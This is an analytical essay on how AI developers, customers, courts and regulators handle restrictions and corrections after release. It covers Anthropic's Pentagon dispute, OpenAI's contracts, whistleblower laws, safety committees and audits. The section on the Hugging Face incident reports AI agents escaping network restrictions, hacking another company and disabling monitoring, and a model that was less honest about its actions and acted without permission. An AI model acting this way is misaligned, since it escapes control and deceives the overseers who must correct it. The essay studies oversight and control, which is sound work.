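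### The two limits Anthropic kept

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year military agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of the lawsuits, set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

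In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Department contract for AI services, so other developers faced the same demand.

A lawful use could break the contract under Anthropic's policy, while the Department's clause would set no limits beyond the law itself. The Department's own lawyers would be the first to interpret that law.

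Anthropic had almost no way to enforce its limits. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit", because the company couldn't see the Department's prompts and couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The Department could therefore have ignored the limits without Anthropic noticing, but it wanted Anthropic's permission.

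A developer without the right to audit how a customer uses its product can learn about that use only by asking, which caused trouble for Anthropic. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. The court record does not show what the executive was worried about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Department that the company had no objection to the use, but Michael still cited the episode as a sign of hostility.

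Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting to approve military operations. By his account, the company suggested in December that the Department could call it in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. Commanders have good reason not to want to depend on reaching a vendor during an operation. But Amodei later wrote in an Anthropic statement that the limits concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The two sides could have agreed on exceptions in advance, which would have met Michael's practical objection but not the Department's objection to having any limits.

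### The measures against Anthropic

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 pm on the 27th to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if Anthropic refused, the Department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Alternatively, the Department might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence requires. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

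Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) attributed the breakdown to the two exceptions. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

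An ordinary customer can threaten to take its own money elsewhere, but the Department of War also threatened Anthropic's sales to other agencies and to thousands of military contractors. Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

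### Two courts and two rulings

Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one in California and one in Washington, D.C., because the Department had relied on two different statutes. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misused the first statute. She stressed that the Department was free to choose another vendor, but it had broken the law by imposing penalties that went much further.

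On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Department under the second statute. Judge Gregory Katsas held that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). His main evidence was that Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding and had still won military work, and that the Department acted against it only when negotiations failed. Lin had put more weight on what officials wrote at the time, including a memo in which Michael listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the risks.

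The judges also described the technology differently. Katsas wrote that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that the Department reasonably feared the company might manipulate the model's design (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin found that Anthropic couldn't access a model after delivery. Both can be true because training can make a model refuse certain tasks wherever it runs. But a delivered copy does not change, so any manipulation would have to come in a new model. The Department and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it, and Lin found nothing in the record explaining why those tests would miss such a change.

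Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington. She wrote that the statute did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Washington ruling lets the Department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the Department, but does not ban it across the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote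 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case.

The Department's supporters have a serious argument about reliability. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, says that a vendor that keeps control over lawful military uses creates "operational uncertainty". An army can't base its plans on a tool that might not carry out an order. This is a good reason to buy a different tool, but a much weaker reason to tell contractors to end unrelated business with the vendor, as Hegseth did in February.

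### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Department on 27 February, the day of the measures against Anthropic. A day later it published parts of the text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) and claimed the deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. OpenAI named three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes", the kind of clause Anthropic had refused.

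Critics focused on surveillance. The original text barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and it tied that ban to existing law. US agencies can buy location records and other personal data from brokers, often without a warrant, and an AI system could combine these records into detailed profiles of millions of people. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said the wording left "legitimate questions unanswered" about legal surveillance with AI, according to TechRadar. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

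On 2 March, three days after the deal, OpenAI announced additional wording for it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributed the change to "widespread backlash" and reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the new wording. The Department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. According to The Intercept (2026), the company's "muddled messaging" that week only raised more questions.

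| Term | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy for military users | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, even where lawful | Foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations |
| The Department's "all lawful uses" | Only what the law forbids | Everything else |
| OpenAI on weapons | Independently directing autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Autonomous weapons for which no rule requires human control |
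| OpenAI on surveillance, 28 February | "Unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information | Monitoring within legal limits, arguably including the use of purchased data |
| OpenAI on surveillance, added 2 March | Intentional domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased data | Unintended collection; surveillance of other people |

The Department is the first to interpret all these terms, because its staff decide what to ask the model. The added wording is an improvement because it explicitly covers purchased data. But it begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so the Department could argue that it forbids only what was already illegal. The word "intentionally" would also give the Department a defence if an analyst swept up Americans' records while looking for someone else.

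The weapons clause depends partly on policies that the Department writes. OpenAI says this doesn't matter because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change could not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. It gives a version date for one directive on autonomous weapons, but the clause on human control refers only to "Department policy". Unpublished parts of the contract may be firmer.

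### Monitoring, audit and remedy

OpenAI's written limits are looser than Anthropic's, but OpenAI has better means of enforcing them. The model runs only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates its own safeguards and can update the classifiers that check for forbidden uses. Engineers with security clearances also work with the Department. OpenAI argues that cloud-only deployment also rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a model running on the device itself. This argument is convincing for a drone that must work without a connection, but less so for a weapon with a reliable data link, which could receive instructions from a distant server.

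A classifier may recognise a request to track named people from their phone records, but it is less likely to determine whether those people are Americans, how the Department got the records or whether a court approved the search. To find out, OpenAI would need the right to inspect records outside its own system, and its published terms don't include that right. The public can check even less, because the work is classified. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, warned that "layers of opacity" would hinder efforts to understand what military AI does in war.

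In his memo, Michael claimed that Anthropic could "disable" its model or change the model's behaviour during military operations, but Anthropic had no means of doing either. OpenAI, by contrast, retains "full discretion" over its safeguards and could change them at any time. The Department may have accepted this because OpenAI had agreed to let it use the models for all lawful purposes. If so, the Department objected less to a vendor's technical control than to the limits the vendor wanted to enforce.

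OpenAI says it can terminate the contract if the Department breaks it. Termination is a blunt remedy, because OpenAI would lose the revenue and its only way to see how the Department uses the model. It would also risk the treatment Anthropic received for refusing to accept a term. A graduated remedy would be easier to use. For example, the contract could let OpenAI suspend one function while an independent reviewer with a security clearance examined the dispute.

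### Clauses in ordinary contracts

Few customers can bargain as the Pentagon does. Most accept a developer's standard terms, which matter when the developer later wants to restrict a model. Businesses want continuity because they have to retest their products whenever the model changes. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. If a contract makes such a promise binding without a safety exception, the developer must either leave a dangerous model running for the notice period or risk legal claims from customers.

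A developer can avoid this trap by reserving the right to restrict a model after an incident, as O'Brien and colleagues recommend. OpenAI's discretion over its military safeguards is a broad version of this right. Such broad discretion has a drawback for anyone who relies on the safeguards, because it also lets a company weaken them under pressure without amending the contract. A better clause would let the developer add restrictions quickly but require notice and the customer's consent before it removed any. It could also name a fallback model and promise a refund, so that customers would have less reason to fight a restriction.

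Customers can use purchasing terms to demand repairs. Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directed agencies to require that the language models they buy be truthful and ideologically neutral. If a vendor fails to comply after a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. A developer would take that remedy seriously, but "ideologically neutral" is a poor standard for a repair because the two sides can disagree indefinitely about whether the vendor has met it.

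A hypothetical contract for a hospital's patient chatbot might require the developer to acknowledge a report of dangerous medical advice within 24 hours, switch off the affected function within three days and supply a repair within 30 days. The hospital would then test the repair with questions the developer had not seen, and could withhold payment until the chatbot passed. One small hospital would struggle to get these terms, but a national health service or a group of hospitals buying together might get them.

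A developer can also have good reasons to loosen a safeguard after a customer complains. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow uses that suited the agency's mission, and the court record contains no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. The agency had asked for an exception that fitted its expertise, whereas the Defense Department wanted Anthropic to give up the right to set any limits.

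Deadlines for repairs are hardest to meet when a model runs on the customer's own systems. Anthropic could not patch a fault in the Claude Gov model itself as it would patch ordinary software. It would have had to train a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers would have had to test and approve while the old copy kept running. Because the developer can't switch off the old copy, a contract for such a system needs to specify who must do so and how soon.

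## Who inside a company can order a change

Windows Central reported that in December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineering lead at Microsoft, warned the company that its image generator, Copilot Designer, made violent and sexual pictures. He could test the product and describe its faults but had no authority to change it. Over the next three months he took his complaint to OpenAI, US Senate staff and Washington's state attorney general. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board.

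### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Jones complained mainly that the tool added harmful content to harmless requests. For example, he said the prompt "car accident" sometimes produced a picture that included a sexually objectified woman (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, Associated Press). He had repeatedly asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it was safer, or at least to change its age rating on phones, according to ABC 17 News' *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. He asked the board for an independent investigation, including into the company's marketing.

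Microsoft had first told him to take his findings to OpenAI, whose DALL-E 3 model the tool used. He did, and also posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. By his account, a manager then told him that the legal team demanded he delete the post, which he did. When his letters to the board and the FTC became public, Microsoft said it appreciated his testing and had recommended that he use its "robust internal reporting channels".

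Sending Jones to OpenAI made some sense because OpenAI had built the model. But he told the Associated Press that people making images through ChatGPT did not get the same harmful results, because OpenAI used different safeguards with the same model. If he was right, Microsoft could have fixed much of the problem with its own filters.

Some filters did change after the publicity. The Decoder (2024) reported that the tool now blocked prompts such as "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", refused to draw children with assault rifles, and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Microsoft said that it constantly monitored and adjusted its filters. The publicity very probably prompted the change, because press reports had linked the blocked phrases to disturbing pictures.

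The tool stayed on the market and still produced violent car crash scenes. Blocking phrases does little about the fault Jones stressed most, because nobody can sensibly ban every innocent request that might produce a harmful image. It also stops people from making harmless posters for either side of the abortion debate.

### What whistleblower laws protect

California already protected employees who report suspected violations of the law, but a company can release a risky AI model without breaking any law. The state's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, closes part of this gap. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only very large models require. These developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk", or use contracts to stop them from reporting it. The employees can report to the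 state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with the problem.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Jones had to write to Microsoft's board himself. Under this rule, a manager can't lawfully keep a qualifying report from the directors, although the directors can still decide not to act on it.

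The law's definitions exclude most of the complaints in this field. A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only in certain ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Jones's pictures would not qualify, and neither would the concerns of OpenAI employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not protect contractors, engineers in other jobs who notice a fault, or anyone who goes to a journalist.

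SB 53 also protects these employees when they report a violation of the law itself, which includes a large developer breaking its own published safety framework. How much this protects them depends on what the framework promises. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign report by lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring, calls it a weaker version of the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document covers models that only employees use, while the newer one deals largely with models released outside the company. An employee who reports a breach of the older document alone would therefore probably have to show a catastrophic danger to be protected under SB 53.

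The EU's general directive on whistleblowers has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and it protects contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects some public disclosures, usually after official channels have failed. But the person must be reporting a breach, so the directive offers little protection to someone who thinks a lawful product is unsafe.

Some employees resign and speak publicly. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's major launches, left the company and wrote in The Atlantic that its "culture is broken", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He said the practice of releasing systems, finding their faults in use and then improving the safeguards "guarantees periodic failures". A resignation can attract more attention than an internal memo, but the company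 loses someone who could have kept arguing for a change.

### The powers of OpenAI's safety committee

Senior managers can normally change a product without asking anyone, as OpenAI's did when they withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update. For severe risks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes a longer procedure in which a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

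The committee gained outside backing in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business. The nonprofit that controlled OpenAI became the OpenAI Foundation, with a stake of about 26% in a new public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission). The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had been reviewing the plan, obtained commitments in return for not objecting.

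The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) says that on safety and security, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order "mitigation measures", and it can stop OpenAI from releasing a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but may not sit on that board.

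Neither document states whether the power extends to models already released, but it probably does for added safeguards. The committee oversees both development and deployment, and a hosted model remains deployed as long as people use it. The text doesn't limit "mitigation measures" to the period before release, so the committee could reasonably demand a new classifier or stricter age rules for ChatGPT.

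The committee's power to withdraw a released model is much less certain. Halting a release is the strongest measure in either document, and OpenAI could argue that a release is over once customers have the model. But under the California agreement, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. Keeping a dangerous model online might count as such an action, but OpenAI has not published the contract that defines the right. The Foundation could also force a withdrawal by using its power to remove the company's directors, though this would be a slow way to deal with an urgent fault.

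The committee's known interventions all concern releases. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain quotes the testimony and notes that the dates and reasons are unknown. Months earlier, Kolter had declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. In the same interview, he said its work covered "the entire swath" of safety issues with widely used systems, which suggests he sees products already in use as within its remit.

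A committee also needs staff and information. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that when OpenAI announced the agreements, it did not answer questions about how the Foundation would stay independent. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members serve part time, and Kolter was then the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board.

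Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined the Foundation's board and the committee that month. *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (Raj) reports that Christiano attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. That appears to meet Delaware's condition that at least two Foundation directors stay off the company's board. Christiano said publicly that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He is unlikely to approve everything management proposes, but because he is a part-time director, he may not hear about every decision he would object to.

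### Decisions around the Hugging Face incident

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested whether people inside OpenAI would stop risky work. The table lists the main publicly known decisions.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it, as far as is known |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Let the evaluation continue | Staff responding to suspicious activity advised against stopping it |
| 7 July | Resume cybersecurity evaluations after a repair | OpenAI; no person or body named |
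| Announced 18 August | Pause some training for two weeks and keep the largest planned run on hold | OpenAI; no person or body named |
| 28 August | Restart the largest run | OpenAI; no person or body named |
| After 20 September | Halt training and evaluation of the most capable models for 11 days | OpenAI; no person or body named |
| Late September | Cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI, after its researchers raised concerns |

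The two earliest decisions came before the attack. According to Not For Private Gain, the staff who linked the suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. Someone could evidently have stopped the work, but the staff who noticed the warning signs did not understand how serious they were. A committee with the power to halt a release could have helped only if someone had told it about the problem, and OpenAI has not said whether anyone did.

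The August pause covered reinforcement learning, or training by rewards, on models that OpenAI meant to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the company as a whole. OpenAI's leadership makes decisions under the Preparedness Framework, so it very likely ordered the pause. The safety committee oversaw the incident review, but this doesn't show that it ordered the pause or set the conditions for restarting. Who ordered the pause matters because managers can end one they ordered themselves once it becomes too expensive.

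OpenAI's own researchers had a clearer influence on the decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said that in internal tests the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release but planned to train future models from the same base. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business.

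None of the decisions in the table took a model away from customers. Pausing research is expensive and delays new products, but it doesn't break other companies' software or take away a chatbot that users like. The case therefore shows that OpenAI will stop internal work after a serious failure, but it is weaker evidence that OpenAI would withdraw a popular model.

### Safeguards added by November

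In August OpenAI gave people closer to the work the authority to stop research. Help Net Security reports that the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Safety, security and research teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. The rule applied to training and evaluations that involved tool use by OpenAI's more capable models, and the company later extended it to all tool-using work with Astra. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

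A rule to pause when people are unsure is a sensible response to the mistake of 27 June. But on 20 September, a month after OpenAI described the rule, a training run escaped its network restrictions. California alleges that OpenAI detected the problem within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. That would be twice as long as the two half-hour limits allow together, but no court has tested the allegation.

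OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after this failure. On 9 November it announced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping AI work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the system can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI built it into the shared infrastructure that runs the models, so a stop doesn't depend on each research team having made its own switch. Control Room can't shorten the time people take to decide, though, and most of the alleged two hours seems to have passed before anyone gave the order.

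OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes checks at three stages: research, use by employees and release to customers. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors them in most internal and external uses. Monitoring is the most relevant of these measures to products already on the market, because it can reveal faults that pre-release tests missed.

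The post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions and the board's committee may oversee them, but it doesn't say which cases must reach either body. A firm rule would be better. For example, OpenAI could require staff to tell the committee within a day whenever a monitoring system fails or a team overrides an alert.

The descriptions of these safeguards come from OpenAI, whose earlier safeguards did not always operate. The company admitted that one of its monitoring systems had not been running on the evaluations involved in the July incident. In early October, it reported that agents in internal use could disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

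### What outsiders could check

AI executives and others demanded details soon after OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions two days later, but the company promised a technical report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI published the report on 26 August.

OpenAI assigned parts of the investigation to outside reviewers. The security company CrowdStrike helped check what had happened on the two companies' networks, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour, according to OpenAI (2026). Such reviews can correct a company's account of what its systems did. As OpenAI described them, the assignments did not cover why employees had let the evaluation continue or what they had told their superiors.

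California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, raised those questions in a lawsuit on 16 November. He said the attack was the predictable result of an "internal culture at OpenAI that prioritizes growth" over safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from them. The defendants include the Foundation, whose committee was supposed to oversee the company's safety decisions.

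The complaint says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents but told state investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK cautions that the larger number does not mean 80 successful attacks. If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases. Private reviewers could have examined the July incident carefully without learning about the rest.

OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. It also pointed to its published reports and new safeguards. Other companies' failures are relevant to what counts as reasonable care, but they don't explain the difference between 27 and 80.

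### Evaluators inside OpenAI

In the same week as the lawsuit, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that will examine its work from inside. An ordinary outside tester sees only a model's answers. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, these organisations will have access, depending on the task, to versions of a model saved during training, source code, data, monitoring systems and the researchers.

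| Organisation | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether selected models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What is missing from OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to find faults and study their alignment |

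Alignment here means how well a model does what its developers and users want. Apollo's access to records of flagged behaviour and interventions is particularly useful because Apollo could compare the alerts OpenAI received with what employees did about them, and discover delays like the one alleged in September.

According to ITPro, the announced terms let the evaluators investigate and publish, but not stop a training run or withdraw a model. Their influence will depend on whether OpenAI acts on their findings or others read their reports. Goodfire will publish its findings but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which may help with repairs more than with public accountability. OpenAI chose the organisations and agreed with them on what they would investigate. The evaluators are not OpenAI employees, so SB 53's protection for safety staff would not cover one who wanted to report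 an urgent danger. Their contracts should therefore let them warn a regulator without OpenAI's permission.

OpenAI described the agreements as the first phase, with reports to follow. The announcement is evidence of access, but the reports are needed to determine whether that access leads to changes.

### The White House accord and the case for audits

OpenAI said the evaluations would also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable.

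An auditor can find out whether a safeguard exists and works, while a committee with enough authority can make management fix it. The committee is of little use if executives control what it learns or can replace its members. OpenAI already had a committee when it signed the accord, so the accord could change more at companies that had none. OpenAI's four evaluation agreements are a visible step toward the independent assessment the accord promises, but they cover particular technical questions and don't amount to an audit of the whole company.

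In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue for such an audit, in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify a developer's claims and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditors would examine released products, internal use of models, security and the way people make safety decisions. They would also read governance records and interview staff. This kind of audit might have shown Microsoft's board how managers handled Jones's warnings, which a test of the image generator alone could not have shown.

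The paper grades audits on four levels, by how much confidence they justify. At the first, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second requires more access to confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, but at the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. OpenAI's evaluators appear to have the access needed for the second level on some questions, but the announced subjects do not include how the company's leaders make safety decisions, which a second-level audit should cover.

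A system in use needs repeated checks because its developer may change the model, its instructions or its filters after an audit. The paper warns that some conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. An annual certificate would be a poor guide to a chatbot that is updated every month. The paper proposes that findings expire when their assumptions no longer hold, and that auditors combine periodic reviews with automatic monitoring and a new review after any serious incident.

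Companies will also prefer lenient auditors if they can choose and pay them freely. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also want standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable result, and a separate body that can revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for Apollo, METR and Transluce, which stand to gain work if audits become common. This is a reason to scrutinise the proposal, but its comparison with financial accounts is sound, since investors don't let a company certify its own books either.

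Much of this structure doesn't exist yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint body for AI safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi. Common standards would make it harder for a company to define its own test and then pass it. But if the three companies also control the body, they would write the rules for their own audits.

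## Why developers resist changes after release

xAI could have switched off Grok's photo editing within hours but took about eight days to impose its first limit. Microsoft kept Copilot Designer on the market through three months of warnings from one of its own engineers. Delays like these don't require bad intentions. A correction can cost a company customers, and the people who must approve it are often those who approved the release.

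### Lost users and dependent customers

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all OpenAI employees. He wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which quotes The New York Times, adds that one goal was to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

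Managers rarely connect a safety improvement with weak growth so directly. GPT-5 had also changed the chatbot's tone, and competitors were improving, so the message doesn't prove that the safeguards drove anyone away. OpenAI published its better results on mental health conversations that same month, so it was pursuing both safety and growth. But a manager who believes that safety drives users away will be slower to approve the next safeguard, even if the belief is wrong. When users are attached to a chatbot, as Replika's were, its developer faces public protest as well as lost revenue.

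A developer can reduce this cost by restricting as little as possible. O'Brien and colleagues offered a range of corrections partly so that a company would not have to choose between doing nothing and shutting a model down. But a narrow restriction leaves gaps, as xAI's did when it covered the Grok account but not the app.

Business customers can be harder to restrict than individuals because they have customers of their own. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, a company raises its customers' hourly prompt limit, and start-ups build automated agents that need the higher limit. Journalists discover that someone is using such agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for several months, exempting only approved customers such as emergency services. Most of the start-ups have done nothing wrong, but their products stop working properly.

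Companies can make changes less disruptive by giving notice and offering a fallback model. OpenAI gave software developers about three months to replace one version of GPT-4o in their products and gave ChatGPT users 15 days, according to a report carried by Ground News' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. But notice doesn't help when a fault is urgent, and a fallback helps only if customers have already tested their products on it.

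### An invented example: a safeguard that costs 3% of users

O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company may fall behind less careful competitors if it withdraws a model as a precaution. Each company might therefore wait, even if all of them would be better off if they all acted.

Suppose two developers have 100 million users each and make $10 a year in profit from every user. A safeguard would save each developer that adopts it $10 million a year in lawsuits and bad publicity. If only one adopts it, 3 million of its users switch to the other, taking $30 million in annual profit with them. If both adopt it, nobody has a reason to switch. The table shows the change in each developer's annual profit, in millions of dollars.

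| | B adopts the safeguard | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts the safeguard | A +10, B +10 | A −20, B +30 |
| A waits | A +30, B −20 | A 0, B 0 |

If B adopts the safeguard, A earns $30 million by waiting and only $10 million by adopting it too. If B waits, A breaks even by waiting and loses $20 million by adopting. A therefore does better by waiting whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both wait and earn nothing, although each would have earned $10 million if both had adopted the safeguard.

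A rule that applies to every company changes this if the fine for breaking it is large enough. Waiting is worth $20 million more than adopting in both columns, so any fine above $20 million makes adopting the better choice. If the regulator catches only half of the violations, the fine has to exceed $40 million. Lawsuits can have the same effect without a rule. If the safeguard saved each company more than $30 million in legal costs, each would adopt it even if the others did not.

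The two companies could also promise each other to add a safeguard. Each would be tempted to break the promise and win the other's users, but might keep it if the other could notice and retaliate. This could work for a visible safeguard, such as a ban on romantic role-play with teenagers. It is less likely to work for a threshold for reporting users to the police, which competitors can't observe.

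Contrary to the earlier assumption, developers would lose some users even under a common rule. Some people would move to an open-weight model or a foreign service outside the rule, and others would use chatbots less. If each developer lost 1% of its users this way, the loss would cancel the $10 million benefit. Developers would still obey a rule with a large enough fine, but they would have no reason to support it. Rules also take time to pass, and companies can use that time to lobby for exemptions.

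### Collingridge's dilemma

Correcting a system usually costs more as more people come to rely on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is still easy to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. Once the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, attributes much of the later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and want it to continue.

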